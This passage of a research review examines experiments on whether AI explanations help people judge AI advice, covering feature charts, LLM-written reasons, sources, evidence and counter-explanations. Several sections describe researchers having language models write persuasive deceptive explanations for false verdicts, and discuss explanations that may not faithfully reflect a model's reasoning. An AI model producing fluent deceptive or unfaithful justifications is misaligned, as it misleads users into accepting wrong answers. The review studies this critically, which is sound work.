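| Seeing outcomes | 0.30 | 0.27 |
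| SHAP chart | 0.15 | 0.09 |
| LIME chart | 0.13 | 0.14 |

Seeing outcomes had a significant effect in both experiments. Among the charts, only SHAP had a significant effect, and only in the first experiment. The charts' effects also depended on which cases the researchers left out of the analysis. Ahn and colleagues conclude that explanations did not robustly improve trust, by which they mean reliance. That is fair, but all four estimates for the charts are positive. A small effect, perhaps half that of seeing outcomes, fits these results at least as well as no effect.

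Ahn and colleagues explain why outcomes mattered more by citing earlier research in which people judged other people by their intentions but machines by their results. The AI was also more accurate than most participants, so those who saw outcomes usually had good reason to rely on it more.

Even so, greater reliance did not improve their predictions much. Seeing outcomes significantly reduced people's errors in the first experiment but not in the second, and the charts did not significantly reduce them in either. People who saw outcomes moved past the AI's estimate more often than those who did not (21% of cases versus 8%), and they also moved away from it more often (7% versus 3%). If following the AI had made their prediction for one couple worse, they gave its advice less weight for the next, much as the lemonade sellers did after the rainy day. This was usually a mistake, because one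 bad prediction was a poor guide to how well the AI would do on the next couple.

Ahn and colleagues found no clear sign that explanations matter more to people who never see outcomes, like the loan officer when she refuses an application. The charts had about the same effect on reliance with and without feedback, though the estimates are too imprecise to rule out a moderate difference.

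## Do explanations make people accept and act on an AI's factual answers?

People also ask AI systems factual questions. Suppose the loan officer asks a chatbot whether an applicant's new business needs a licence, and the answer is yes. She might believe it, adopt it by writing in his file that he needs a licence, and act on it by refusing the loan because he doesn't have one. She could also stop partway, either by believing the answer but ringing the council before writing anything down, or by writing it down but granting the loan anyway.

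Written explanations have usually made people more likely to believe and adopt an AI's factual answers, including wrong ones. They made no clear difference in an experiment where people could also read the evidence themselves. These experiments ended once participants had rated a claim or chosen an answer, so they can't show whether explanations made anyone act on the AI's answers afterwards. The participants were members of the public, and the AI text came from language models released by January 2025, which are weaker than the best current ones.

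### Belief in health claims

In *Right, No Matter Why*, Sergeeva and colleagues (2023) measured belief by asking 300 people in the United States to rate ten health statements from −10 (certainly false) to 10 (certainly true). A simulated fact-checking system then gave its verdict on each statement, and participants could change their ratings. Five of the ten verdicts were wrong.

One group saw only the verdict. Another also saw implausible reasons, which were vague, supported the opposite conclusion or had nothing to do with the claim, such as a remark about cats in reply to a statement about humans. A third group saw plausible reasons that ChatGPT 3.5 had written. The table averages the results for the ten statements:

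| | Verdict alone | Implausible reasons | Plausible reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moved towards the verdict | 58% | 60% | 69% |
| Changed sides, or took a side for the first time | 24% | 25% | 35% |
| Average shift towards the verdict | 2.7 points | 2.8 points | 4.6 points |

Sergeeva and colleagues' figures suggest that the content of an explanation mattered a good deal. Plausible reasons added about 2 points to a shift of 2.7, while implausible reasons added almost nothing. The researchers nonetheless call the effect of the explanation's quality much smaller than that of a bare verdict, which moved more than half of the participants. Plausible reasons seem to have affected both stages of Vodrahalli and colleagues' two-stage model, persuading more people to use the advice and making those who used it move further.

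The reasons did not help people tell right verdicts from wrong ones. Plausible reasons raised the share of people who moved towards the verdict from 60% to 66% when it was right, and from 55% to 72% when it was wrong. The gap between these increases may not mean much, because there were only five statements of each kind and people who already agreed with a right verdict had less reason to move. But on three of the five statements with wrong verdicts, participants had leaned towards the truth on average before they saw any advice. Bare verdicts reversed none of these leanings, implausible reasons reversed one, and plausible reasons reversed all three.

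Of the participants given implausible reasons, 42% criticised the quality of the advice in their comments. Yet the group as a whole shifted its judgments about as far as people who had seen no reasons. Apparently they ignored the explanation and accepted the AI's verdict. They risked little by doing so, because the experiment gave them little incentive to be accurate.

### Belief in news headlines

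Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2025), in *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs*, also measured belief. They analysed 11,780 ratings from 589 people in the United States. Each person rated 20 news headlines from 1 (definitely false) to 5 (definitely true), before and after seeing an AI's verdict. About half the participants saw only "true" or "false", and the rest also saw reasons written by GPT-3. Around half the verdicts were wrong. The group's 2024 preprint, *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI*, reports 1,192 people and 23,840 ratings because it includes participants who judged trivia, but its main results also concern the headlines.

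The researchers call an explanation deceptive if it supports a wrong verdict. To produce such explanations, they had GPT-3 complete sentences such as "This is TRUE because..." about false headlines. They then picked out the best candidates, so the results apply to well-chosen false explanations rather than average ones.

Wrong AI verdicts without explanations raised belief in false headlines by 0.71 points and lowered belief in true ones by 1.72 points. Adding deceptive explanations increased these effects by 0.32 and 0.72 points, or more than 40% each.

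Danry and colleagues also found that deceptive explanations changed people's ratings more than honest ones did, by 0.40 points on true headlines and 0.29 on false ones. They suggest this is because false claims are more novel and emotional. The difference could also come from the limits of the rating scale. Someone who rates a true headline at 4 can move up by only one point after an honest explanation, but down by three after a deceptive one. If people's initial ratings were closer to the truth than to the opposite, deceptive explanations could produce larger changes without being more convincing, and the researchers' measure, the size of the change in rating, doesn't correct for this. They also had not planned the comparison in advance. Their finding that reasons made false verdicts more persuasive is better supported.

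One trivia example in the preprint is also mislabeled. It treats the statement that an aircraft's black box is black as true and GPT-3's explanation that it is bright orange as deceptive, but flight recorders are orange. It seems that even researchers who were checking the facts could miss a fluent false explanation.

### Whether the reasons support the verdict

Sergeeva and colleagues' result suggests that people pay at least some attention to what an explanation says. Danry and colleagues tested this more directly by asking whether each explanation was logically valid, meaning that if the explanation were true, the verdict would have to be true too. One false headline claimed that Planned Parenthood, an American provider of reproductive health care, had announced an "Abort-a-Palooza". GPT-3's explanation supporting the headline described a bus tour for a campaign with a different name.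 The explanation looks invalid, because the tour could be real and the headline still false.

People's belief in false headlines was 0.35 points lower when the deceptive explanation was invalid than when it was valid. This fits poorly with the idea that any reason is enough to persuade people. Danry and colleagues cite the best-known evidence for that idea, a 1978 experiment by Ellen Langer and others in which people were more likely to grant a request that came with a reason, even a trivial one. Perhaps people think less carefully about granting a small favour than about whether a headline is true.

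Danry and colleagues hope that teaching people logic would protect them from false explanations, but the evidence for this is weak. Each headline had only one deceptive explanation, so the valid and invalid explanations were about different headlines, and the invalid ones may have happened to defend less believable claims. On true headlines, logical validity made no significant difference, and invalid explanations were, if anything, slightly more effective at making people doubt them.

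People who did well on a short test of reflective thinking were not significantly more resistant to deceptive explanations. People who said they knew a lot about the subject believed false headlines slightly more when the headlines came with a deceptive explanation. They may have been overconfident, but the researchers measured only how much people thought they knew, and asked them after they had rated the headline.

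### Why fluent reasons need not be faithful

Both experiments relied on a language model's ability to argue for either side. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) used the same ability in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*. For each question, they asked ChatGPT why the right answer was correct and why the wrong answer was correct. It produced a fluent paragraph each time that needed only minor edits.

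Kim and colleagues point out that these paragraphs give reasons to believe an answer, but may not accurately describe how the model reached it. Similarly, a lawyer's closing speech gives reasons to acquit without explaining why the lawyer took the case.

The way language models produce text helps explain this gap. A model writes a small piece of text at a time, and each new piece depends on the text so far. Once an answer begins with "No", the sentences that follow only have to be a likely continuation. They may draw on the same information that produced the "No", but nothing guarantees it. Developers then train models on people's preferences, and people tend to prefer longer and more detailed answers. This encourages explanations that satisfy readers, whether or not they reflect how the model reached its answer.

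Some newer models write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer, so the reasoning could in principle lead to the answer. Researchers disagree about how far it does. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, cite experiments in which models reached correct answers after intermediate text that made no sense to a reader. They add that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic appear to show users a summary of the reasoning, which is a further step removed from the model's calculation. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, however, reports results suggesting that models' explanations are not simply made up.

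For a factual question, though, an unfaithful explanation can still be useful. Kim and colleagues asked whether more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil. The explanation of the right answer, "No", gave Brazil's population as about 213 million and the continent's as about 440 million. A reader can look up both numbers and do the division, whether or not the model did. She mainly needs the stated facts to be true and to support the answer, and a faithful account of the model's calculation might not include any facts about Brazil.

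### Adopting the AI's answer

Kim and colleagues first watched 16 people answer questions with ChatGPT in June 2024. Participants ended up agreeing with ChatGPT's first answer in 33 of 34 cases when it was right and in 9 of 13 when it was wrong. When they made a second attempt, asking it further questions with suggested prompts, they changed their answers in only 3 of 47 cases.

The researchers then ran an experiment with 308 people in the United States, who answered eight yes-or-no or two-option questions with the help of a chatbot called Theta. Theta was fictional, but its text came from ChatGPT and the search engine Perplexity, both using GPT-4o. The researchers varied whether Theta was right, whether it gave an explanation and whether it listed three sources with links. Participants could follow the links but not search the web. They then submitted their own answers, so this experiment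 measured adoption.

| Theta gave | Agreed when Theta was right | Agreed when Theta was wrong | Correct answers overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| An answer alone | 67% | 78% | 45% |
| An explanation | 78% | 83% | 48% |
| Sources | 73% | 68% | 53% |
| An explanation and sources | 80% | 77% | 52% |

When people saw the answer alone, they agreed with wrong answers more often than right ones, because the researchers had chosen questions that fewer than half the participants in a pilot had answered correctly.

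Explanations raised agreement with right answers by 11 percentage points and with wrong answers by about 5, though the analysis did not clearly show that the two effects differed. Theta was right only half the time, so the overall gain in accuracy was small. If the same percentages held for an AI that was right nine times in ten, explanations would raise the share of correct answers by about 9 points. But they would also make people more likely to believe the AI's wrong answers, and people would have seen fewer mistakes to make them suspicious.

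Unlike explanations alone, sources both raised people's agreement with Theta's right answers and lowered their agreement with its wrong ones, so people relied on Theta more appropriately. Adding an explanation to the sources brought back much of the over-reliance.

Sources helped even though 189 of the 308 participants never clicked a link. When Theta was wrong, people who had clicked answered correctly 37% of the time, compared with 24% for those who had sources but didn't click. People who choose to check are probably more careful in other ways, so the links probably don't explain the whole difference. Most people who clicked still gave the wrong answer. The sources in this experiment were real and relevant. Kim and colleagues cite research which found that AI search engines often list sources that don't support what the text claims, and such links would presumably help less.

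### Contradictions that people can see

Three of the twelve explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. For example, the wrong answer to the Brazil question was "yes", but its explanation gave populations of about 213 million and 430 million, and the first is just under half of the second. People agreed with wrong answers 73% of the time without an explanation, 83% with a consistent explanation and 70% with one that contradicted itself. A contradiction therefore roughly cancelled the persuasive effect of explaining.

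This comparison is weaker than the main one because Kim and colleagues did not assign contradictions at random, so the difference could partly reflect the three questions that had them. Still, 70% of people accepted an answer that its explanation refuted, even though the paragraph was under 180 words and required no specialist knowledge. A contradiction between two distant parts of a long technical answer would be much harder to spot.

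The explanations that exposed mistakes did so because they gave readers something to check. A warmer or more confident explanation of the Brazil answer might have left out the numbers and would probably have misled more people.

### Answers that people can't check

Palod and colleagues studied people who could not easily check an AI's answers. They gave high-school graduates mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from the entrance examination for India's leading engineering colleges. The participants knew enough to follow some of an explanation but usually not enough to solve the problem. Each participant judged whether eight answers from the language model DeepSeek R1, four right and four wrong, were correct. The experiment therefore measured belief, and a bonus of 25 cents for every correct judgement gave participants a modest incentive to take care.

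There were five groups of 25. One saw only the answers, and the others also saw the model's full reasoning, a summary of the reasoning, an argument that the answer was right, or arguments for and against it. The first two columns below follow from the accuracy figures in the paper:

| Shown with the answer | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | False trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 61% | 53% | 47% |
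| Full reasoning | 76% | 55% | 42% |
| Summary of reasoning | 65% | 52% | 44% |
| Argument for the answer | 75% | 58% | 44% |
| Arguments for and against | 68% | 47% | 41% |

Palod and colleagues define false trust as the share of accepted answers that were wrong. Their introduction states that reasoning and one-sided arguments significantly increased false trust, but by this definition it was highest in the group that saw no explanation. They discount that group's figure because people with so little information couldn't distinguish right answers from wrong ones. That is true, but the purpose of a baseline is to show how people judge answers without an explanation.

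The researchers call the model's reasoning persuasive but not informative, which seems too harsh. People who saw the full reasoning accepted 15 percentage points more of the right answers and only 2 points more of the wrong ones, so they must have learned something from it. The one-sided argument fits that description better, because it also raised acceptance of wrong answers, though by less than it raised acceptance of right ones.

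If a model can argue for either answer, it makes sense to show both arguments and let the reader compare them. In these figures, two-sided explanations gave the best balance and were the only kind that noticeably lowered the rate of accepting wrong answers, from 53% to 47%. But each group judged only about 100 wrong answers, so the drop amounts to about six judgements and could easily be chance.

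Participants rated the model's full reasoning and a summary of it as the least helpful explanations for understanding how the model reached its answer. Because the model wrote the reasoning on the way to its answer, that text should have been the most likely to describe the process faithfully. If readers find it less helpful than an argument written afterwards, their ratings are a poor way to choose between the two.

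### Reading the evidence directly

In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) put the evidence on the same page as the AI's answer. Their 208 participants assessed eight claims from professional fact-checking websites, such as the claim that a windmill can never generate as much energy as it took to build. A small language model, Qwen2.5-14B, classified each claim as true or false and gave its certainty as a percentage. Participants could click to open the two documents the model had based its verdict on.

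Participants imagined that their job was to publish assessments of such claims, and chose either to use the AI's verdict or to do more research. This also measures adoption, but Kim and colleagues' participants did not have the option of doing more research. Choosing that option does not mean rejecting the verdict, and it may be the right choice even when the verdict turns out to be correct.

One group saw an explanation of the verdict, another saw an explanation of why the model was more or less certain, and the third saw text that only repeated the verdict and the percentage.

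| | Used right verdicts | Used wrong verdicts | Opened all the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 73% | 36% | 83% |
| Explanation of the verdict | 76% | 39% | 57% |
| Explanation of uncertainty | 71% | 32% | 55% |

The three groups did not differ significantly in how often they used the AI's verdicts, right or wrong. But far fewer people opened every document when they had an explanation, so they seem to have used it partly as a summary. If their decisions really were equally good, explanations saved them some reading. With about 70 people in each group, though, the experiment could have missed a difference of a few percentage points in over-reliance.

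Warren and colleagues conclude that access to the evidence made people more critical. They may well be right, and some participants' comments support this by describing how they caught errors because the explanation didn't match the documents. But every participant had the evidence, so the experiment can't show what would have happened without it. The option to do more research could also explain why participants accepted wrong verdicts less often than those in Kim and colleagues' experiment.

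Only three participants never opened a document, whereas most of Kim and colleagues' participants never followed a link. The obvious reason is that the documents were easy to open, on the same page. Another is that the researchers had told participants to treat the evidence as reasonably reliable. In an early trial, people were so absorbed in the documents that they ignored the AI. The researchers therefore added a five-minute limit and changed the question from whether the claim was true to whether to use the AI's verdict.

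Showing evidence also caused problems. The researchers had removed the names of the sources to avoid bias, so participants guessed at their quality, and some took statistics as a sign that a source was respectable. The model's stated certainty also swayed participants, who used 63% of the high-certainty verdicts and 47% of the low-certainty ones. Certainty was no guide to accuracy in this experiment, because the researchers had chosen claims so that right and wrong verdicts each came with both high and low certainty.

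### Trust and acceptance

In Sergeeva and colleagues' experiment, people who reported more trust in the AI tended to move further towards its verdict. The average correlation was about 0.30 when the AI gave only a verdict, but only about 0.16 when it added plausible reasons. The researchers suggest that people rely on the system's reputation when they have nothing else to judge by, and otherwise judge the argument.

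Danry and colleagues found that people who trusted AI more were more easily misled by false verdicts given without an explanation, but trust did not significantly increase the extra effect of a deceptive explanation. Distrust of AI in general may therefore do little to protect people from a well-written false argument.

The correlation of 0.425 between trust and reliance in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* comes from Warren and colleagues' experiment, so the two papers count as one piece of evidence. Warren and colleagues, however, report negative correlations within each of their three groups (−0.35, −0.17 and −0.35). The groups hardly differed in average trust or in how often they used the verdicts, so combining them could not produce a strongly positive correlation. A sign is probably wrong somewhere. Participants' comments suggest that people who trusted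 the AI more did follow it more, but the correlation deserves little weight until someone rechecks the data.

### From an answer to an action

A change of belief may be too small to change what someone does. In Sergeeva and colleagues' experiment, plausible reasons moved 69% of people towards the verdict, but only 35% ended up on a new side. Someone whose rating of whether a remedy works moves from −8 to −3 is less sure that it is useless, but still has no reason to buy it. People also need more certainty for some actions than for others. A person might repeat a claim to a friend on weak evidence but want much better evidence before stopping a prescribed medicine.

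The imaginary publishing job in Warren and colleagues' study comes closest to an action based on a factual answer, but nobody published anything, so no reader was misled. The lemonade sellers in Ben David and colleagues' experiment did act on advice, but they could follow it without believing any particular fact.

After each answer, participants in Kim and colleagues' study could write a follow-up question for Theta or say that they were satisfied, which gives some evidence of what people would do next. When Theta was wrong and gave no sources, 65% of those who saw only the answer wrote a question, compared with 28% of those who also saw an explanation. If the loan officer behaved the same way, a wrong answer about the licence would be more likely to reach the applicant's file unchecked if it came with an explanation.

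## Do explanations help people reject wrong advice?

Explanations usually don't help people reject wrong advice. In studies that compare AI advice with and without explanations, people who see explanations tend to accept wrong advice about as often as people who don't, and sometimes more often. Explanations have helped more when they made the advice easy to check or gave reasons to doubt it.

Complementary performance, where a person and an AI together do better than either alone, depends on the person rejecting the AI's wrong advice. A loan officer who never overrides the AI when it is wrong can at best match its accuracy, however well she understands how it works.

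### When people and the AI are equally good

By 2020, several experiments had found that people made better decisions when an AI explained its recommendations. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, pointed out that in nearly all of them the AI alone did better than people did with its help. In one, people trying to spot fake hotel reviews were right 51% of the time alone and 75% with an AI's help, but the AI alone was right 87% of the time. Explanations could have improved people's results there just by making them agree with the AI more often.

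Bansal and colleagues therefore used an AI that was about as accurate as the participants. It was RoBERTa, a language model far weaker than current ones. They recruited 1,626 people through Mechanical Turk for three tasks, and about 100 in each condition passed a screening test and finished. In two of the tasks, participants read 50 reviews of beers or books and decided whether each was positive or negative. People in a pilot study got 87% of the beer reviews and 85% of the book reviews right without help, and the AI got 84% of each. In the third task, participants answered 20 questions from a preparation book for the American law-school admission test. People in the pilot got 67% right, and the AI got 65%. Guo and colleagues later reanalysed the data from this third task.

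One group in each task had no AI. The others saw the AI's answer and its confidence as a percentage, and most of them also got one of these explanations:

- The case for the AI's answer. On the reviews, LIME highlighted the words that had counted most. On the law questions, a researcher wrote a sentence or two.
- The case for each of the AI's two likeliest answers.
- An adaptive explanation, which covered both answers when the AI was unsure and only the first when it was confident.

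Participants learned after each case whether they were right and earned more for correct answers. They could also earn a bonus on the reviews by scoring above 90%, which nobody could do by always agreeing with the AI.

In every condition, people with the AI did better on average than people or the AI alone. On the beer reviews, for example, participants without AI were right 82% of the time, and those who saw the AI's answers and confidence were right 89% of the time. Those who also saw explanations were right 88% of the time. No explanation significantly improved accuracy in any task compared with showing only the answer and confidence. Having a person instead of LIME choose the highlights on the reviews didn't help significantly either.

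Explanations affected which answers people accepted. On the beer reviews and the law questions, participants who saw an explanation supporting the AI's answer did better when the AI was right and worse when it was wrong, so the gains and losses roughly cancelled out. On the book reviews, the same kind of explanation improved performance by 5% when the AI was wrong. Most of the AI's mistakes on the book reviews were easy to spot, and Bansal and colleagues suggest that participants who noticed them learned to rely on the AI less.

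It was hard for the explanations to improve on the confidence scores, which already indicated where most of the AI's mistakes were. In each review task the AI made eight mistakes, and seven of them were among the 25 reviews on which it was less confident. A participant who took more care over those reviews could have caught nearly all the mistakes.

Adaptive explanations were meant to help people reject wrong advice. Participants who saw them agreed with the AI less often when it was unsure, but their overall accuracy did not significantly improve. The AI was right on 18 of the 25 reviews where its confidence was low, so rejecting all of those answers would have meant rejecting 18 correct ones to avoid 7 wrong ones. Participants still liked the adaptive explanations. In the beer task, 70% of those who saw adaptive explanations with highlights chosen by a person rated the AI's help as useful,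 compared with 57% of those who saw only its answer and confidence.

### Advice without a confidence score

Some AI systems don't show how confident they are, and explanations might help more when users lack that information. Alufaisan, Marusich and colleagues (2021) tested explanations without confidence scores in *Does Explainable Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?* They recruited 300 participants from Mechanical Turk. Half predicted whether defendants would reoffend within two years, and the other half predicted whether people had a high income. In each half, 50 people had no AI, 50 saw its predictions and 50 saw predictions with explanations. The AI's small prediction models were right about 69% of the time on reoffending and 84% on income.

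Each explanation was an if-then rule that fully determined the prediction. In a hypothetical example, the loan officer might read that the AI predicts repayment for any applicant who has never defaulted and asks for less than a tenth of their annual income, whatever else is in the application.

On the income task, participants did significantly better with the AI's predictions than without them, but adding explanations made no significant difference. On the reoffending task, even the predictions made no significant difference. Participants followed correct predictions more often than wrong ones, so they could tell them apart to some extent. Explanations did not detectably improve this ability and did not make people follow the AI more often.

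Participants spent about as long on predictions with an explanation as on those without, so they may have hardly used the rules. With 50 people in each group, the experiment could also have missed a small benefit. Only 14 of the 200 people with AI advice were more accurate than the AI, and ten of those 14 had seen no explanations, so their results don't suggest such a benefit.

On the income task, people who saw predictions with explanations did much better than people with no AI. Alufaisan and colleagues also tested a group that saw predictions alone. Without that group, they might have credited the explanations with an improvement that the predictions could have produced by themselves.

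### Used-car prices

An experiment with a much newer AI had a similar result. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* tested advice from the language model GPT-5.1 on 240 people in Germany and Austria who had some experience of buying or assessing used cars. Each participant received a flat fee to judge whether the prices in 16 online advertisements were reasonable or too high. Three car experts had decided the correct answers, and the researchers chose the advertisements so that the AI was right about 75% of them.

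Everyone saw the AI's overall verdict, which was based on both the photographs and the specifications. One group saw only this verdict. A second group also saw a written explanation. A third saw the overall verdict and two more, one based only on the photographs and the other only on the specifications. A fourth saw all three verdicts, each with an explanation.

| | Followed right advice | Rejected wrong advice | Appropriate reliance |
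|---|---|---|---|
| Overall verdict | 68% | 44% | 61.8% |
| With separate verdicts | 72% | 36% | 63.1% |
| With an explanation | 72% | 40% | 63.9% |
| With both | 77% | 35% | 66.9% |

Appropriate reliance was about five percentage points higher with the fullest display than with the simplest. But people with the fullest display followed correct advice about 10 points more often and wrong advice about 8 points more often, much as if they had just become more willing to agree. This improved their results because the AI was right three times in four. Agreeing every time would have raised their score further, to 75%.

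The written explanations did less harm than the separate verdicts. Across the four groups, explanations raised the share of right advice that people followed from 70% to 75%. The share of wrong advice they rejected fell from 40% to 38%, which could easily be chance. Each participant saw only about four wrong verdicts, so the experiment can't rule out a modest effect in either direction. The improvement in appropriate reliance was only just significant on a one-sided test.

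People were significantly worse at rejecting wrong advice when they saw the separate verdicts. When the two verdicts agreed, showing them raised the share of right advice that people followed from 71% to 80%, but cut the share of wrong advice they rejected from 37.5% to 25%. When the verdicts disagreed, showing them made no difference to what people did. Participants seem to have taken agreement as confirmation that the advice was right. It wasn't evidence of that in this study, because the researchers had chosen advertisements so that the AI was right equally often whether or not its verdicts agreed. Both verdicts also came from the same model, which could make the same mistake twice. In a real system, agreement might be a better sign that the advice is right, and trusting it would then be more sensible.

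Explanations can also turn people against an AI without improving their judgement. In *When Should Humans Override AI?*, Gallaga describes an experiment in which some explanations highlighted gender and others highlighted task-relevant facts. People who saw gender highlighted suspected bias and overrode the AI 4.5 percentage points more often, but their overrides were no more accurate than the other group's. If the loan officer saw gender on her bar chart, she would have good reason to complain about the system, but she still wouldn't know whether this applicant would repay.

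### Highlights and similar photographs

In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance*, Casolin, Salim and Newell (2024) tested whether some forms of explanation work better than others. They asked 274 people, mostly students and Mechanical Turk workers, to identify the birds in 12 photographs using reference pictures. Participants answered before and after seeing each suggestion from an older image classifier, which identified seven of the birds correctly.

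One group saw only the AI's suggestion. A second saw the photograph with SHAP highlighting on the parts that most influenced the suggestion. A third saw the two photographs from the AI's training data that it treated as most similar, and a fourth saw those two photographs with SHAP highlighting.

| | Switched to right advice | Kept a right answer against wrong advice | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
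| No explanation | 41% | 89% | 66.9% |
| Highlighting | 33% | 84% | 65.5% |
| Similar photographs | 49% | 79% | 65.4% |
| Similar photographs with highlighting | 50% | 73% | 63.4% |

Casolin and colleagues found no evidence that any of the explanations improved reliance. Participants shown similar photographs accepted wrong advice more often, although the photographs seemed to help them predict what the AI would suggest. The percentages in the first two columns are rough, because a participant who never faced the relevant kind of disagreement counted as 50%.

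All four groups, with or without explanations, achieved complementary performance, meaning that their final answers were more accurate on average than both the AI's answers and their own first answers. However, participants who started out less accurate than the AI improved with its help but did not end up significantly better than it. Those who started out at least as accurate as the AI finished ahead of it, mainly because they were already good at the task. Among these stronger participants, only those without explanations showed any sign of gaining from the advice, and that evidence was weak.

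The best explanation format may also depend on the user. *Examining Interactions Between User Characteristics and Explanation Modalities on Inducing Complementarity* (2025) found that users' openness and experience affected which forms of explanation led to complementary performance in a geography-guessing task. A format's average result could therefore hide benefits for some users.

### Made-up and mistaken explanations

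If people used explanations to judge advice, they should notice when an explanation has nothing to do with how the AI works. In *My, my, how can I resist you?*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2023) tested this with "bogus explanations", their term for explanations that sound plausible but have no connection to the AI's calculation.

Eighty people guessed whether each of ten songs had come first or last in the Eurovision Song Contest between 1980 and 1998. They could read the lyrics and listen to a 20-second clip. They then saw the predictions of an invented AI, which was right half the time, and could change their answers. Half the participants also saw explanations. The researchers produced these by picking a line of each song at random and telling ChatGPT to explain the prediction as if that line had influenced it most.

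People rarely changed their answers when the AI disagreed with them. They switched 8% of the time on average, with or without explanations. Seven people with explanations switched at least once, compared with ten people without. The paper's abstract says that fewer people followed the AI when they saw bogus explanations, but such a small difference could easily be chance. The group with explanations also happened to do better before seeing any advice (70% right, compared with 63%), so they may have had less reason to change their answers.

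Spillner and colleagues suggest that answering first may have made people stick to their choices. Participants may also have trusted what they heard more than an AI that had processed only the lyrics.

Participants' comments suggest that they had not recognized that the explanations were flawed. Nobody pointed out that ChatGPT sometimes mentioned the singer's delivery or the song's tempo, although the researchers had told participants that the AI had only the artist, country and lyrics. Of the 23 people who commented on how plausible the explanations were, most found them at least somewhat plausible, and only one noticed that they contradicted each other.

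People who saw explanations also reported slightly more trust in the AI, with a median of −0.22 compared with −0.55 on a scale from −2 to 2. Only 31 people completed that questionnaire, so this is weak evidence at most. No group saw genuine explanations, so the experiment can't show whether people would have treated those differently. However, Spillner and colleagues cite a 2019 study by Malin Eiband and others in which explanations that conveyed no information affected trust about as much as real ones.

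Genuine explanations can be mistaken too. Morrison and colleagues studied this by asking 136 people to identify birds from photographs. An older AI, more accurate than many of the participants, gave them advice. The study compared correct and incorrect explanations, more and less assertive advice, and participants who knew more or less about birds. Casolin and colleagues report that example photographs were especially misleading when they did not match the AI's suggestion.

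Suppose the AI correctly identifies a sparrow but shows example photographs of another species. A participant might reject the right answer because the examples look wrong, without looking at the bird again. Casolin and colleagues think Morrison's participants used the examples in roughly this way, to decide quickly whether to trust the AI rather than to check its answer.

### Explanations that people can check

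Vasconcelos and colleagues, as summarised by Casolin and colleagues, treat over-reliance on AI as a choice. Checking advice takes time and effort, but accepting it unchecked risks a mistake, so people check when they expect the benefit to outweigh the effort. Many researchers have instead assumed that the mere presence of an explanation makes people trust an AI blindly.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a participant loses a 50-cent bonus if she accepts a wrong answer, and that she thinks the AI is wrong one time in five. If checking caught every mistake, it would save her 10 cents on average, so she would check only if she were willing to do the work for less than that. She would be more likely to check if an explanation made checking easier or if the bonus were larger. But if checking the explanation takes as much work as answering the question alone, she might as well ignore it.

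Vasconcelos and colleagues found support for both predictions in five studies. Explanations reduced over-reliance when they were easier to understand, and people were more likely to engage with them when they were paid more for good performance. This may help explain why people paid a flat fee, such as those judging car prices, used explanations so little. Bansal and colleagues did pay for accuracy, but only five cents for each correct answer about a review.

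Even an explanation that takes no effort to read may not show whether the advice is right. Raymond Fok and Daniel Weld, who had both worked on Bansal and colleagues' experiment, argued in 2024 that explanations rarely lead to complementary performance. They said an explanation's value depends on whether it lets the person verify the answer. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* uses this argument to explain its results. The written explanations described how the AI had reached its verdict but gave participants no new evidence about the car.

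The loan officer might learn from a SHAP chart that renting a home added four points to the applicant's predicted risk, but she still wouldn't know whether the prediction was right. If she read instead that he was behind on two other loans, she could check his credit file, and she would catch a mistake if it showed no such loans.

Explaining a model can even distract people from the case in front of them. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues found that people who saw how a model reached its predictions could be less likely to notice its large errors. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* attributes this to people focusing on the model's reasoning, while Alufaisan and colleagues attribute it to too much information. Either way, an accurate explanation of the model could make the loan officer worse at spotting an absurd prediction.

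Similar past cases sometimes give people something to check the advice against. Casolin and colleagues cite an image-classification study by Humer and others in which examples helped people identify wrong advice, but showing the important parts of the image did not. They also describe a study by Chen and others in which people found highlighted features easier to use but were more accurate with examples.

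Two differences between the studies could explain why examples worked better in Chen and colleagues' study than in Casolin and colleagues'. Chen and colleagues labelled their examples, so participants could see what each one was supposed to be, whereas Casolin and colleagues did not. Chen and colleagues' participants also had to think aloud, which may have made them study the examples more carefully.

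### Making people think first

Designers can also make people think before they accept advice, for example by delaying the advice or making people wait before they answer. Psychologists call these techniques cognitive forcing functions. Buçinca and colleagues tested several in 2021 and found that they reduced over-reliance but demanded more effort, which the people who most need to slow down may be least willing to make.

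Srinivasan and Thomason (2026), in *Adjust for Trust*, intervened only when a person's trust in the AI was very low or very high. In the main version of the experiments, people with university degrees each answered 30 two-option school science questions. For each question, they answered, saw a simulated AI's answer and confidence, and answered again. They then learned the right answer and rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 10. In another version, doctors made diagnoses.

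Before trying any explanations, Srinivasan and Thomason checked whether trust predicted what people did next. People with high trust accepted more wrong answers, and people with low trust rejected more right ones. The correlations between trust and the switch rate were between 0.80 and 0.95, far stronger than in the questionnaire studies. One reason may be that participants rated their trust just before the next question. But the researchers also calculated the correlations from the average switch rate at each level of trust, which hides differences between individual decisions and makes the relationship look stronger.

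They then compared a system that never changed its behaviour with one that responded to the user's last rating:

- **Trust below 5.** The system added three or four sentences supporting the AI's answer, which GPT-4o had written in advance. Under-reliance fell by 13–31% in different versions of the experiment, and accuracy improved by 10–19%.
- **Trust above 8.** The system added a counter-explanation, which gave one or two reasons why the AI's answer might be wrong. Over-reliance fell by 10–23%, and accuracy improved by 8–20%.

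These figures cover only the moments of low or high trust when the person and the AI initially disagreed. Showing the same explanations all the time generally worked less well. In one version, people with low trust rejected even more right answers when supporting explanations were always shown, perhaps because they had already seen such explanations given for wrong answers. Combining the two adaptive methods gave the highest accuracy in both versions that included it.

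The counter-explanations reduced acceptance of wrong advice by arguing against the AI's answer rather than describing how the AI had reached it. A plain ten-second pause at moments of high trust also reduced over-reliance, so people may have needed a reason to stop more than an explanation.

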